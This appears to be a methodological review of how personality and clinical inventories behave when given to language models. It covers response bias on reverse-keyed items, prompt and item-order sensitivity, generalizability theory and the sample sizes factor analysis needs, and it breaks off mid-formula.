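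Larger models were slightly less biased, but the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was never statistically significant, ranging from −.14 to −.25 depending on the trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open-weight ones, significantly so for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' median bias matched the human median for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the human median for openness and extraversion.

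Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with the average human profile, where the proprietary models look worse. Across the instruments with reverse-keyed items, the proprietary models had a mean bias of .23, against .48 for open-weight models and .09 for the average human profile. This comparison is unfair to the models because averaging thousands of people cancels out individual biases in opposite directions, so the average profile has less bias than a typical person. The medians are the better guide, and they suggest that the best models are not far from human levels of response bias on a standard personality inventory.

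### How much bias reaches the scores

The 84% bias share for neuroticism describes the raw answers, not the differences between models' neuroticism scores. The IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so most of the bias cancels out in the average score, which equals the trait plus (33 − 27)/60 = one tenth of the bias. Squaring that tenth, the bias contributes .01 × .84 = .0084 to the variance of the scores, while the trait contributes .16. Bias therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance in the scores, compared with 84% if all 60 items were forward-keyed.

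This makes the study's main conclusion, that models' psychological profiles are "largely a measurement artifact", too broad for the IPIP-NEO, though it fits unbalanced questionnaires much better. On a nearly balanced questionnaire, the problem is that models differ little in anything except bias, so the remaining differences between their scores may be small. Those differences could still be reliable, since an average correlation of only .05 between items gives a 60-item scale an alpha of .76.

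Items written for language models can have the same problem. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) describes a questionnaire about how models characterize themselves, which includes pairs of opposite statements to detect acquiescence. One of its two main scores correlated with the acquiescence index at .44 to .64 across three versions of the form, so the two shared 19% to 41% of their variance.

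Showing that a model's profile is repeatable doesn't rule out response bias, because a model that always leans towards 4 will also have a very repeatable profile. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports that profiles from repeated administrations contain stable information about which model is answering, and presents them as response patterns rather than as evidence of inner states. That cautious reading is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that a model's response bias is itself stable in direction and size, at least within the same inventory.

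### Is it really a response bias?

Models might instead misunderstand reverse-keyed items. Suppose a model associates stress with a rating of 4 and ignores whether a statement affirms or denies it. It would give 4 to both "I get stressed out easily" and "I am relaxed most of the time". In the equations this looks like a bias of 1, but the model does not generally choose high numbers, and it might give 2 to every item about extraversion.

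There is some evidence that other systems misread reverse-keyed items. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares human survey answers with those of general-purpose language models and of "decision models" used as synthetic survey respondents. On an index of acquiescence, the decision models differed from people by between −0.27 and +3.54 human standard deviations, while the median for general-purpose models was 0.21. In five decision models, almost all of the shift came from reverse-keyed items, and the forward-keyed answers were closer to the human ones, whereas a general tendency to agree should affect both kinds of item.

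Meyer and colleagues checked whether negation could explain their results, since language models often handle words like "not" badly. When they left out reverse-keyed items containing a negation, the correlation between forward and reverse answers changed by between −.03 and +.08, depending on the trait. An impulsivity questionnaire in the risk battery also fits the general pattern, although only one of its 30 items contains a negation. Negation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but models could still be misreading items like "I keep my cool", which reverse the meaning without a negation. Better evidence against misreading is that each model's bias is stable across traits. If models were responding to an item's topic and ignoring its direction, the apparent bias should change from one trait to another.

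The prompt format doesn't seem to have much effect on the correlation between reverse keying and internal consistency either. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its probabilities for each answer, and whether the response options appeared in the usual order or reversed. Across ten conditions, the correlation stayed between −.83 and −.95. Models above and below the median size gave similar results. But the proprietary models answered only in the standard format, so these checks cover only open-weight models.

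Flipping the response scale for every item did not help. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, flipping it for only half the items, which would balance the inventory without rewriting statements.

### Limits of the evidence

Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero, so a slight preference for one answer can look like a rigid one. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the pattern was the same when the researchers used the answer probabilities. However, single answers at temperature zero are a poor basis for estimating how biased a particular model is.

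The confidence intervals also treat the 56 models as independent, although some belong to the same model line. The published interval for ρ on neuroticism is +.51 to +.80. If the 56 models carried only as much information as 25 independent ones, the interval would widen to about +.39 to +.85. That corresponds to a bias share of 70% to 92%, still far above the human figure of 9%.

The evidence about the most capable models is much weaker. Meyer and colleagues report that ρ was lower among the ten proprietary models but still positive, and they treat this result as descriptive. With ten models, even a correlation of +.5 would have a confidence interval from −.19 to +.86. We therefore can't say whether the differences between leading commercial systems mostly reflect trait or bias.

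### Social desirability

Meyer and colleagues' equations would count socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, as a trait rather than a response bias. Chatbots may respond this way because developers train them to be helpful and pleasant. A model that presents itself as emotionally stable will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". If it answers 2 to the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 4 to the reverse-keyed ones, its trait estimate is 3 + (2 − 4)/2 = 2, a low neuroticism score, and its bias estimate is (2 + 4)/2 − 3 = 0.

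Social desirability therefore can't account for the 81–90% of variation that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias. It could account for some of the rest, but only if some models favor socially desirable answers more strongly than others. An equally strong tendency in every model would shift all their scores by the same amount and add nothing to the variation.

They also doubt that the bias comes from sycophancy, because some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. This rules out a uniform tendency to agree, but sycophancy could still be one influence among several, since training could produce more of it in some models than in others.

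Balanced keying does not control for social desirability, so researchers need a different kind of questionnaire to detect it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of a pool of statements on a nine-point scale. The researchers then built 30 pairs of statements that concern different traits but are about equally desirable. A model has to indicate which statement in each pair fits it better, and how strongly. It can't agree with both, and neither choice makes a much better impression than the other.

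### Alphas near .8 on a clinical inventory

Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about internal consistency in *MindShift*. They used the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements, and concentrated on its 15 "content scales", which cover problems such as anxiety, depression, anger and cynicism. Alphas were around .8 for most of the models, similar to those of people, and the researchers took this as evidence that the scales work for language models.

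The respondents in this study differed in kind from those in Meyer and colleagues'. Each model answered under 100 persona prompts, and again with added psychological descriptions such as "I am always brooding, prone to tears, pessimistic". Each model has its own alpha. At temperature zero, a model's answers can change only when the persona does, so the rows used to calculate each alpha must be personas. A high alpha therefore suggests that the model plays its personas consistently. It is not evidence that models differ from each other in anxiety or depression, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

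Even as evidence of consistent role-play, an alpha of .8 is not a demanding standard here. The MMPI-2 content scales have 16 to 36 items (*Interpretation of MMPI-2 Content, Supplementary, and PSY-5 Scales*, University of Minnesota Press, 2015). An alpha of .8 requires an average correlation between items of .20 on the shortest scale and .10 on the longest. Response bias alone could produce these correlations if answering "true" always raised the score. If personas answered "true" to half of the items on average, a standard deviation between personas of 22 percentage points in that rate would give the shortest scale an alpha of .8, and 16 points would do the same for the longest.

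Whether this could have happened depends on how many items count towards the scale when the answer is "true". One model's results suggest that most do. Falcon 7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time and scored above average on 13 of the 15 content scales. It scored well below average on L and K, two scales that measure defensiveness. This is expected, because all 15 items of L and 29 of the 30 items of K count only when the answer is "false" (University of Minnesota Press, *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales*, 2015).

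The MMPI-2 has checks for careless or biased answers, and Vasiliuk and colleagues used two of them. The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) uses 20 pairs of statements with opposite content to detect respondents who say "true" or "false" to everything. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) detects random answers. A score above 80 on either makes a profile invalid. Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded Falcon 7B Instruct because of its TRIN score, and they found lower alphas among models with high VRIN scores. The lower alphas show little about traits, because random answers don't correlate and therefore always tend to lower alpha.

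These checks are better than alpha alone, but the TRIN cut-off is meant for extreme cases. A score of 80 is three standard deviations above average, and a weaker bias can still raise alpha. Qwen2.5-72B without instruction tuning may be an example. The scores below are scaled so that the average across models and personas is 50 and the standard deviation is 10.

| Model | Average of 15 content scales | L | K |
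|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 58 | 38 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57 | 38 | 39 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 41 | 67 | 64 |

Qwen2.5-72B scored within five points of Falcon 7B Instruct on all 18 scales that Vasiliuk and colleagues report, including the two on which Falcon was below average. Yet Falcon is the only model they describe as excluded for its TRIN score. LLaMA-2 7B Chat has the opposite profile, which could come from a tendency to answer "false" or from a tendency to deny problems and claim virtues. The scale scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

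*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 had a high TRIN score when given the MMPI-2 in June 2023. The paper suggests that the answers might mix the views of the many people who wrote the training data, and that the profile might still be usable in light of the other validity scales. Mixed views could explain some inconsistency, but they don't explain why the inconsistent answers favour "true".

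Vasiliuk and colleagues got their best evidence by changing the persona. When they added a strong description of a problem, such as severe depression, the scores of large instruction-tuned Qwen-2 and LLaMA-3 models on the matching scale moved in the expected direction 98–100% of the time. A fixed tendency to answer "true" can't produce that shift, so these models were responding to the content of the description. But Vasiliuk and colleagues published the shifts only for the matching scale. A description of depression might also raise the scores for anger, cynicism and family problems, if it makes the model answer "true" to unpleasant statements in general.

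## How much scores change with wording, order and repetition

Cronbach's alpha comes from a single administration of an inventory, so it leaves open whether the models would get the same scores again. Researchers who describe a model's scores as stable may mean any of the following:

- The model gives the same answers when the researcher repeats the same prompt.
- The model gets the same score when the researcher changes the prompt but not its meaning.
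- A group of models keeps the same ranking through both kinds of change.

Scores are often stable when the same prompt is repeated. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), trait scores hardly varied across five trials with a neutral prompt. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in an eating disorder questionnaire 50 times. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the score was identical every time. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports high volatility across repeated measurements, but it also says that changes in the input strongly affect scores, which is a separate problem from variation under an identical prompt.

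Scores on the same questions can also change during a conversation. The simulated patients' scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of the five models tested. In *Stable Personas* (2026), by contrast, self-ratings hardly changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns, although observers' ratings of the more pronounced personas fell.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose four models answer a neuroticism scale under two prompts that mean the same thing, twice each. All of these scores are invented:

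| Model | Prompt 1, run 1 | Prompt 1, run 2 | Prompt 2, run 1 | Prompt 2, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.38 | 2.32 | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| B | 2.22 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| C | 2.48 | 2.42 | 2.92 | 2.98 |
| D | 2.92 | 2.98 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

The two runs correlate at .98 under either prompt, but the models' average scores under the two prompts correlate at only .38. A researcher who used only prompt 1 would report excellent retest reliability and conclude that B is the calmest model. Under prompt 2, B scores half a point higher than under prompt 1, and A is the calmest.

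Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach (of Cronbach's alpha) and colleagues set out in 1972, describes this situation by splitting the variance of the scores into components. Here each score has five parts:

score = overall average + model + prompt version + model × prompt version + run noise

The standard estimates for the sixteen scores are:

| Component | Variance | Pattern that produces it |
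|---|---|---|
| Model | .037 | Some models score higher whatever the prompt |
| Prompt version | .005 | One wording raises every model's score |
| Model × prompt version | .059 | A wording raises some models' scores more than others' |
| Run noise | .002 | Scores change when nothing else does |

Each model's particular reaction to a prompt recurs when the prompt is repeated, so the variance from that reaction (.059) counts as signal in retest reliability, which is (.037 + .059) / (.037 + .059 + .002) = .98. Across prompt versions, the same variance counts as error, and reliability is .037 / (.037 + .059 + .002) = .38, a ratio called a generalizability coefficient. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, also defines reliability as the share of variance that comes from the respondents. Neither ratio includes the prompt version component, because it shifts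 all the models' scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. That component does matter when a researcher compares a model with human norms.

A full analysis would also include the items. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the equivalent design for essays, with people, tasks and raters. The corresponding factors in an inventory are models, items and prompt versions, which give three main effects, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. Without repeated runs, the analyst can't separate the three-way interaction from noise.

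Even a large model component is not proof of a trait, because response bias can persist across prompts too.

### Item order, paraphrases and conversation history

Equivalent prompts can give different scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, and found that scores differed across three ways of asking the same questions and also changed when the response options were reordered.

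In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) tested the problem on a much larger scale, with over two million answers. They used the BFI and the 27-item Short Dark Triad (SD3), which measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Their method section lists 29 models with up to 671 billion parameters, but the comparisons by size group cover 23, only four of them with at least 50 billion. In the basic experiment, each model answered the items in 250 random orders, one item at a time, with the items in each run sharing a conversation. The temperature was zero, so nearly all the variation in a model's answers came from the order of the items.

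The main measure was the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across the 250 orders. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. This order effect is real but milder than the paper's phrase "persistent instability" suggests.

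How much a trait score changes depends on whether its items shift together. A BFI trait score averages about nine items. Suppose each item has a standard deviation of 0.3. The trait score then has a standard deviation of 0.1 if the items shift independently, and 0.3 if they all shift together. Whether that variation is large depends on how much trait scores differ between models, which item-level standard deviations don't measure.

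Tosato and colleagues also varied several other conditions:

| Condition | Effect on the spread of a model's answers |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing the items, compared with reordering them | No clear difference below 50 billion parameters, more spread above |
| Keeping earlier items in the conversation | Much more spread below 50 billion, less above |
| Reasoning in writing before answering | More spread |
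| Items rewritten to suit language models | No clear difference |
| Buddhist monk or teacher persona | Less spread |
| Persona with schizophrenia | More spread |
| Antisocial persona | No clear difference |

The results for large models come from only four of them. A two-sided signed-rank test on four models can't give a p-value below .125, so the published values, all below .01, must come from comparisons of individual items within those models. The results are therefore evidence about these four models but provide little evidence about large models in general. The abstract's claim that "misaligned personas" increase variability is also too broad, since only one of the two clinical personas increased it.

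The first two rows are relevant to how an inventory should be administered. Presenting each item in a separate conversation completely removes the effect of item order, but not the effect of paraphrasing. It also reduces the spread of scores for small models. Large models were more consistent when the items shared a conversation, perhaps because they matched their earlier answers.

In most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models, reasoning made the final digit more predictable within each run but made the answers more varied across runs. This can happen because the model writes a different argument each time, and each argument leads almost inevitably to one answer. The digit probabilities after a single argument therefore understate how much the model's answers vary. Tosato and colleagues ran this experiment at a temperature of 0.6, so sampling also contributed to the variation.

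### Prompt artifacts compared with differences between personas

A shift of a given size matters more when the differences of interest are small. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, therefore varied the prompt and the persona in the same experiment. They gave the BFI and SD3 to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model played five personas, and the researchers wrote or collected five versions of each of four parts of the prompt:

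- the description of the persona
- the instructions
- the item
- the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E, a–e or x1–x5)

Combining all the variations gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125 prompts per item. The researchers recorded the model's probabilities for the five response options under each prompt and compared these distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of scale points that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model always answers 3 under one prompt, and under another answers 3 with probability 0.4 and 4 with probability 0.6, the distance is 0.6.

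For the same persona and BFI item, the answers to two equivalent prompts were on average 0.50 to 1.05 points apart, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instructions or the option symbols had a larger effect than rewording the persona or the item. The two largest Qwen3 models put about 2% or less of their probability on answers outside the five options, yet their answers were still around 0.6 points apart, so failure to follow the answer format doesn't explain the result.

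Schwager and colleagues then calculated how much of the explained variation came from these supposedly irrelevant changes:

artifact share = variation explained by the four prompt parts / (variation explained by the four prompt parts + variation explained by the choice of persona)

A share above 50% means that the wording and format of the prompt affected the answers more than the persona did. This happened for most BFI items in most models. The persona had more influence in larger models, but some items were still above 50% at 14 billion parameters. On the SD3, the median item had a share of 80–100% in most models.

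These percentages depend heavily on the choice of personas. The researchers took the five from a general dataset and did not select them for contrasting traits. One is a 28-year-old who likes street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances. That description doesn't make it obvious how she would answer an item about revenge, so it is unsurprising that persona had little influence on the SD3. More extreme personas would probably have reduced the artifact share.

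The versions were also not all equivalent. One rewording of a persona changed her procrastination into "the heavy weight of economic pressure". This can't explain the main result, because rewording the persona usually had little effect. Changing the instructions and option symbols had the largest effects, and those versions were much closer to equivalent.

The experiment's most useful result for small batteries is that scores differed by half a point or more between reasonable prompts. Its artifact share compares the effect of prompts with that of personas, but a study of 25 models needs to compare the effect of prompts with differences between models. The 13 models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, so leading commercial systems may be less sensitive to prompts.

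### Whether rankings survive a change of prompt

Most direct evidence on rankings comes from outside personality research. According to *GYROval*, Mizrahi and colleagues compared paraphrased prompts on 25 benchmark tasks and found that on 15 of them, at least one pair of paraphrases gave negatively correlated rankings of the models. This result reflects the worst case, because a task with many paraphrases has many pairs and only one has to disagree. In research on values, *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had models play fictional characters and real people, and found that the ranking of these personas across conversation topics was less stable than in humans.

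Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied generalizability theory to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt versions. In a second dataset, where models judged whether responses were safe, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. A capable model will find the correct answer to a knowledge question under most wordings, and 94% of the safety ratings were "safe". These results probably don't carry over to inventories, because an item like "I worry about things" has no correct answer for a language model.

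*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) used questions closer to those in an inventory. Eight models gave their preferences about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and repetitive work, through five question formats, five times each. Three models, including Claude, had missing scores, so the following estimates come from the other five. Of the variance specific to a model's preferences, 87.6% depended on the format and 12.4% was common to all formats. The generalizability coefficient for a model's profile of preferences was .348.

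The formats differed far more than paraphrases do, since one asked for a choice between two outcomes and another for an exchange rate. Hung's figures therefore probably overstate the effect of rewording an inventory. Comparing similar formats can also be misleading. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost the same results (r = .99), but the choices correlated at only .01 and −.29 with the two formats that asked how much of a downside the model would accept.

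Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, try to avoid unstable questionnaire scores by measuring traits from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. They prompt the model to express a trait, then to suppress it, and locate its activations under a neutral prompt between the two extremes. They report that the resulting scores are more stable than questionnaire scores. But researchers still have to write the prompts that define the extremes, and another model has to rate the responses to those prompts. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial systems don't provide.

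### Machine individuality

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) provides good evidence that models differ from each other in stable ways, despite the large effects of wording and format. (Wulff also co-authored Meyer and colleagues' study of response bias.) Kriegmair and Wulff asked ten open-weight models to rate over 100,000 words on 14 dimensions, including pleasantness, concreteness, morality and association with gender. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 74.9 million ratings.

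The analysis used crossed random effects, which means that it estimated the variation due to words and to models at the same time:

rating = overall average + word + model + model × word + run noise

The word component reflects differences between words that are shared across models, for instance when they rate one word as more pleasant than another. The model component is response bias, a model's general tendency to rate words higher or lower. The model × word component, which Kriegmair and Wulff call idiosyncrasy, reflects a model repeatedly rating a particular word higher or lower than its response bias and the consensus would predict. Idiosyncrasy accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender association. In simulated data without any idiosyncrasy, the estimate stayed below 0.033%.

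The model component absorbs any constant response bias and the noise component absorbs random sampling, so neither could produce this result. A model's deviations on one dimension were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from those of other models. Each dimension had its own rating instructions, so this pattern is unlikely to be a reaction to a single wording.

One response style could still be mistaken for idiosyncrasy. A model might use more of the scale than others, giving very high ratings to words the others rate fairly high and very low ratings to words they rate fairly low. The model component doesn't capture this because the deviations go in both directions. The word component averaged 32.1% of the variance, so if models stretched or compressed the consensus by about 30%, this would contribute 0.3² × 32.1, or about 3 percentage points. That is a small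 part of 16.9%, but it could be most of the 4.8% for pleasantness.

The result doesn't show that inventory scores are valid. Each dimension had only one set of instructions, and the equation has no term for prompt version, so the 16.9% may include reactions to the combination of a word and a particular prompt, as retest reliability did in the invented example. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when words appear in context and whether they predict behaviour.

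A model could give its own firm answer to each of 60 neuroticism items, and repeat it under every prompt, without having a neuroticism trait. The items measure a trait only if models that answer one item in the neurotic direction also tend to answer the others that way. Otherwise, the differences between models on individual items largely cancel out when the scorer adds up the items. Models can therefore differ from one another in stable ways and still produce the near-zero correlations between items that Meyer and colleagues found on balanced scales.

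### What more runs, prompts and models can fix

Variance components also allow a researcher to predict how reliable a different design would be. Each source of error shrinks in proportion to the number of things the researcher averages over. When every model answers the same items under the same prompts, the error variance of a model's trait score is

(model × item) / items
+ (model × prompt) / prompts
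+ (model × item × prompt) / (items × prompts)
+ run noise / (items × prompts × runs)

Only the last term contains the number of runs. More runs can therefore reduce run noise and nothing else, while more prompt versions reduce both run noise and the models' reactions to particular wordings. With the components from the invented example, which already average over items, 30 administrations per model would give the following results:

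| Prompt versions | Runs of each | Reliability across prompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | .38 |
| 2 | 15 | .55 |
| 5 | 6 | .76 |
| 10 | 3 | .86 |
| 30 | 1 | .95 |

Repeating a prompt takes the same resources as running a new one, so a study with room for 30 runs should usually use different prompts instead of repeating one. A few repeats are still useful for estimating how much scores vary between runs of the same prompt.

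Real data show the same pattern. Doubling the number of runs in Hung's study would raise the generalizability coefficient from .348 to .378, while doubling the number of question formats would raise it to .516. Reaching .80 would take about 38 formats. For the safety ratings, Messing calculates that using three prompts and three judges would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Adding two more prompts and running everything eight times would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

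Averaging over prompts can't remove an error that all the prompts share, such as a tendency to choose high numbers. The prompts should also differ in their instructions and option symbols, because those had the largest effects in Schwager and colleagues' experiment. Thirty paraphrases of the items under one set of instructions would miss most of that variation.

Adding more runs or prompts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few models, and that uncertainty also affects estimates of reliability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether models keep their relative positions across four safety benchmarks and four scaffolds, the software and instructions that surround a model in use. The generalizability coefficient was .251, but with only five models its 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to .879, so the true reliability could be anywhere from useless to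 good.

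## How many models a factor analysis needs

A few dozen models give only a rough estimate of the correlations on which a factor analysis depends. Suppose that ratings of "I worry about things" and "I get stressed out easily" correlate at .40 across a group of models. The 95% confidence interval depends on the size of the group:

| Models | 95% interval for a correlation of .40 |
|---|---|
| 25 | .01 to .69 |
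| 50 | .14 to .61 |
| 244 | .29 to .50 |

With 25 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to very strong. The intervals also assume independent models, so they are too narrow when many of the models are related.

A 240-item questionnaire has 28,680 pairs of items. Even if no two items were related, a sample of 25 models would produce about 1,400 correlations stronger than ±.40 by chance. A factor combines many correlations, so some of these errors cancel out. How well they cancel depends on the items and the number of models.

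### Why there is no fixed minimum

For a long time psychologists relied on rules of thumb for sample size, which *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) collected and rejected. Some rules set a minimum number of people: 100 (Gorsuch), 200 (Guilford) or 250 (Cattell). Others set a minimum number of people per item, either five (Gorsuch) or ten (Everitt), which comes to 300 or 600 people for a 60-item inventory. The panel of 244 models would meet only the minimums of 100 and 200, and panels of 25, 50 or 56 models would meet none of them.

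The rules for sample size conflict with each other and with the evidence. MacCallum and colleagues cite a study that recovered the structure of a 16-scale personality inventory from 48 people, or three per scale. For a 90-item inventory, the same researchers needed 112 people, or 1.2 per item. But the old minimum of 100 is still in use. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reports that a sample of 88 gave no stable factor structure, and suggests falling below that minimum as a reason. A shortfall of 12 is a weak explanation, since good items can work with fewer than 88 respondents and poor ones can fail with several hundred.

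According to MacCallum and colleagues, the number of respondents needed depends mainly on the items' communalities, and also on the number of factors and the number of items per factor. An item's communality is the share of its variance that comes from the factors. With a single factor, the communality is the item's squared loading, so a loading of .7 gives .49. The remaining variance is unique to the item.

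Factor analysis assumes that the unique parts of different items are uncorrelated. That may be true in the whole population, but in a sample of 25 models, two unrelated quantities typically correlate at about ±.2. The larger the unique parts, the more these chance correlations distort the result. If two items on the same factor each have a communality of .8, their true correlation is .8, and the chance correlation between their unique parts has a weight of only .2, so it shifts the observed correlation by about .04. If the communalities are .3, the true correlation is .3, the weight is .7 and the shift is about .14.

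MacCallum and colleagues tested this reasoning on 3,600 simulated samples of 60 to 400 respondents. The simulated questionnaires had 10 or 20 items and three or seven factors. Communalities were high (.6 to .8), low (.2 to .4) or mixed (.2 to .8). The researchers compared each sample's loadings with the true ones using the congruence coefficient, the cosine similarity of two sets of loadings, and counted an average of .92 or more as good.

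| Respondents | Conditions for good recovery of the factors |
|---|---|
| 60 | Three factors, with high or mixed communalities |
| 100 | High or mixed communalities |
| 200 or 400 | Any condition except seven factors with low communalities |

Small samples also often gave no usable solution, because the calculation did not converge or gave an item a negative unique variance. With 60 respondents and seven factors, only 40% of samples gave a usable solution when communalities were high, and 4% when they were low.

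The simulation was easier than a real study in one respect, because the analysis always used the correct number of factors. A researcher who gives an inventory to language models doesn't know that number.

### Samples below 50

Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, studied a case much closer to a small panel of models. Behaviour geneticists often compare inbred strains of animals, and each row of their data is the average of many animals from one strain. They may have fewer than 30 strains, but the averages are very reliable, as is a model's average over 30 runs.

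The simulations used samples of 10, 20, 30 and 50 strains, with communalities of about .8 to .9. Recovery was good in most conditions but fell sharply below about 20 strains. Sample size explained 51% of the variation in recovery, and the number of factors (two or four) explained another 29%. Increasing the number of measured variables from 10 to 40 made almost no difference, so a longer questionnaire is unlikely to compensate for having too few models.

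De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009), in *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes*, also found that samples well below 50 can be enough. Their guidelines emphasize high communalities and many items per factor, as Brooks et al. (2023) note. Brooks et al. also cite simulations in which the minimum was about 60 under the best conditions. The minimum depends on how closely the factors must match the true ones.

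Schönemann (2013), in *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis*, doubts that favourable conditions are common. Another researcher had claimed that a standard test of factor models has considerable power with only ten respondents. Schönemann notes that the average communality in the simulation behind that claim was far above any found in a review of 20 years of factor analyses. With realistic communalities, the test had almost no power at 30 respondents and little at 100.

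Whether 25 or 50 models are enough therefore depends on how high the items' communalities are when models answer the inventory. A model's stable, peculiar reaction to one item counts as unique variance, and averaging over runs doesn't remove it. Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings suggest that such reactions are common. So averages can be highly reliable and still have low communalities, which makes the comparison with inbred strains too optimistic.

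Average correlations between items roughly indicate the communalities, since the two are equal when all items load equally on one factor. Meyer and colleagues found an average of .61 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, which would be high enough for a small sample. But that average mostly reflected response bias, and the average on balanced instruments was close to zero. A few dozen models may therefore be enough to find a response-bias factor but too few to find the traits. The alphas of Contreras's five scales imply average correlations of about .45 to .59, even among the items kept after selection. For communalities around .5, MacCallum and colleagues suggest 100 to 200 respondents.

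### The rank limit

Analysts usually decide how many factors there are by looking at the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the respondents' scores on one weighted sum of the items, on a scale where a single standardized item has a variance of 1. The eigenvalues add up to the number of items, so in a 60-item inventory an eigenvalue of 12 represents 20% of the total variance.

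When each model contributes one row of data, the item correlation matrix has at most n − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, where n is the number of models. With two models, all the differences lie along a single line, so any two items on which the models differ correlate at exactly 1 or −1, and one component explains all the variance. Each additional model adds at most one more direction. With 25 models, there are at most 24 non-zero eigenvalues, whether the models answer 60 items or 6,000.

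Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, and for each questionnaire kept only the models that had answered every item. Only two models remained for an inventory of coping strategies. The first component explained 100% of the variance because, as they note, the data had only two rows.

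About 7% of the answers were missing under the neutral prompt, so the usable sample was often much smaller than the full panel of 50 models. Thirty-nine models had complete answers to a 60-item Big Five inventory, 31 to a 100-item HEXACO inventory and nine to an anxiety inventory. The anxiety inventory has 39 distinct items, but a correlation matrix computed from nine models has at most eight non-zero eigenvalues.

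The differences between the averages of 25 models span only 24 directions, even if each run has its own row. Fifteen runs of each model make 375 rows, which can give up to 374 non-zero eigenvalues if there are enough items. But when every item has its own conversation, all variation other than the differences between the models' averages is run-to-run noise.

### When items outnumber models

A confirmatory factor analysis of a 60-item Big Five inventory has 130 free parameters in its simplest form:

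- 60 loadings, one per item
- 60 unique variances, one per item
- 10 correlations between the five factors

A simple confirmatory factor model fixes the variance of each factor at 1 and allows each item to load on only one factor. In principle, the 1,830 variances and covariances of 60 items are more than enough to estimate its parameters. However, with 25 language models, all 1,830 are calculated from only 1,500 average answers, one per model for each item.

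The usual method, maximum likelihood, breaks down here for a more specific reason. It looks for the parameters that minimize

F = ln|Σ| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − ln|S| − p

where S is the observed covariance matrix, Σ is the matrix that the factor model implies, p is the number of items, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal and the vertical bars denote a determinant. The determinant of S is zero if some weighted sum of the items has exactly the same value for every respondent. With 60 items and 25 models, there are at least 36 independent sums of this kind. The formula then requires the logarithm of zero, which doesn't exist.

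According to Preacher and MacCallum, a researcher who can't use maximum likelihood loses the chi-square test of fit and the fit indices that depend on it, including the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which helps to decide how many factors to keep. Least-squares methods still work because they only minimize the differences between the implied and observed correlations. They will return loadings for 25 language models and 60 items without warning that the loadings are unstable.

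Pooling the runs can also make the calculation possible. With 375 rows and 60 items, the determinant of S will normally be above zero, and software will report a chi-square. But the determinant is above zero only because answers vary from run to run, and the chi-square wrongly treats runs of the same model as independent observations.

### Factors in pure noise

If items are truly unrelated, every eigenvalue in the population is 1. In a sample, some are much larger, because a few of the chance correlations will happen to line up. For p items and n independent respondents, the largest eigenvalue to expect from noise is approximately

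(1 + √(p/n))²

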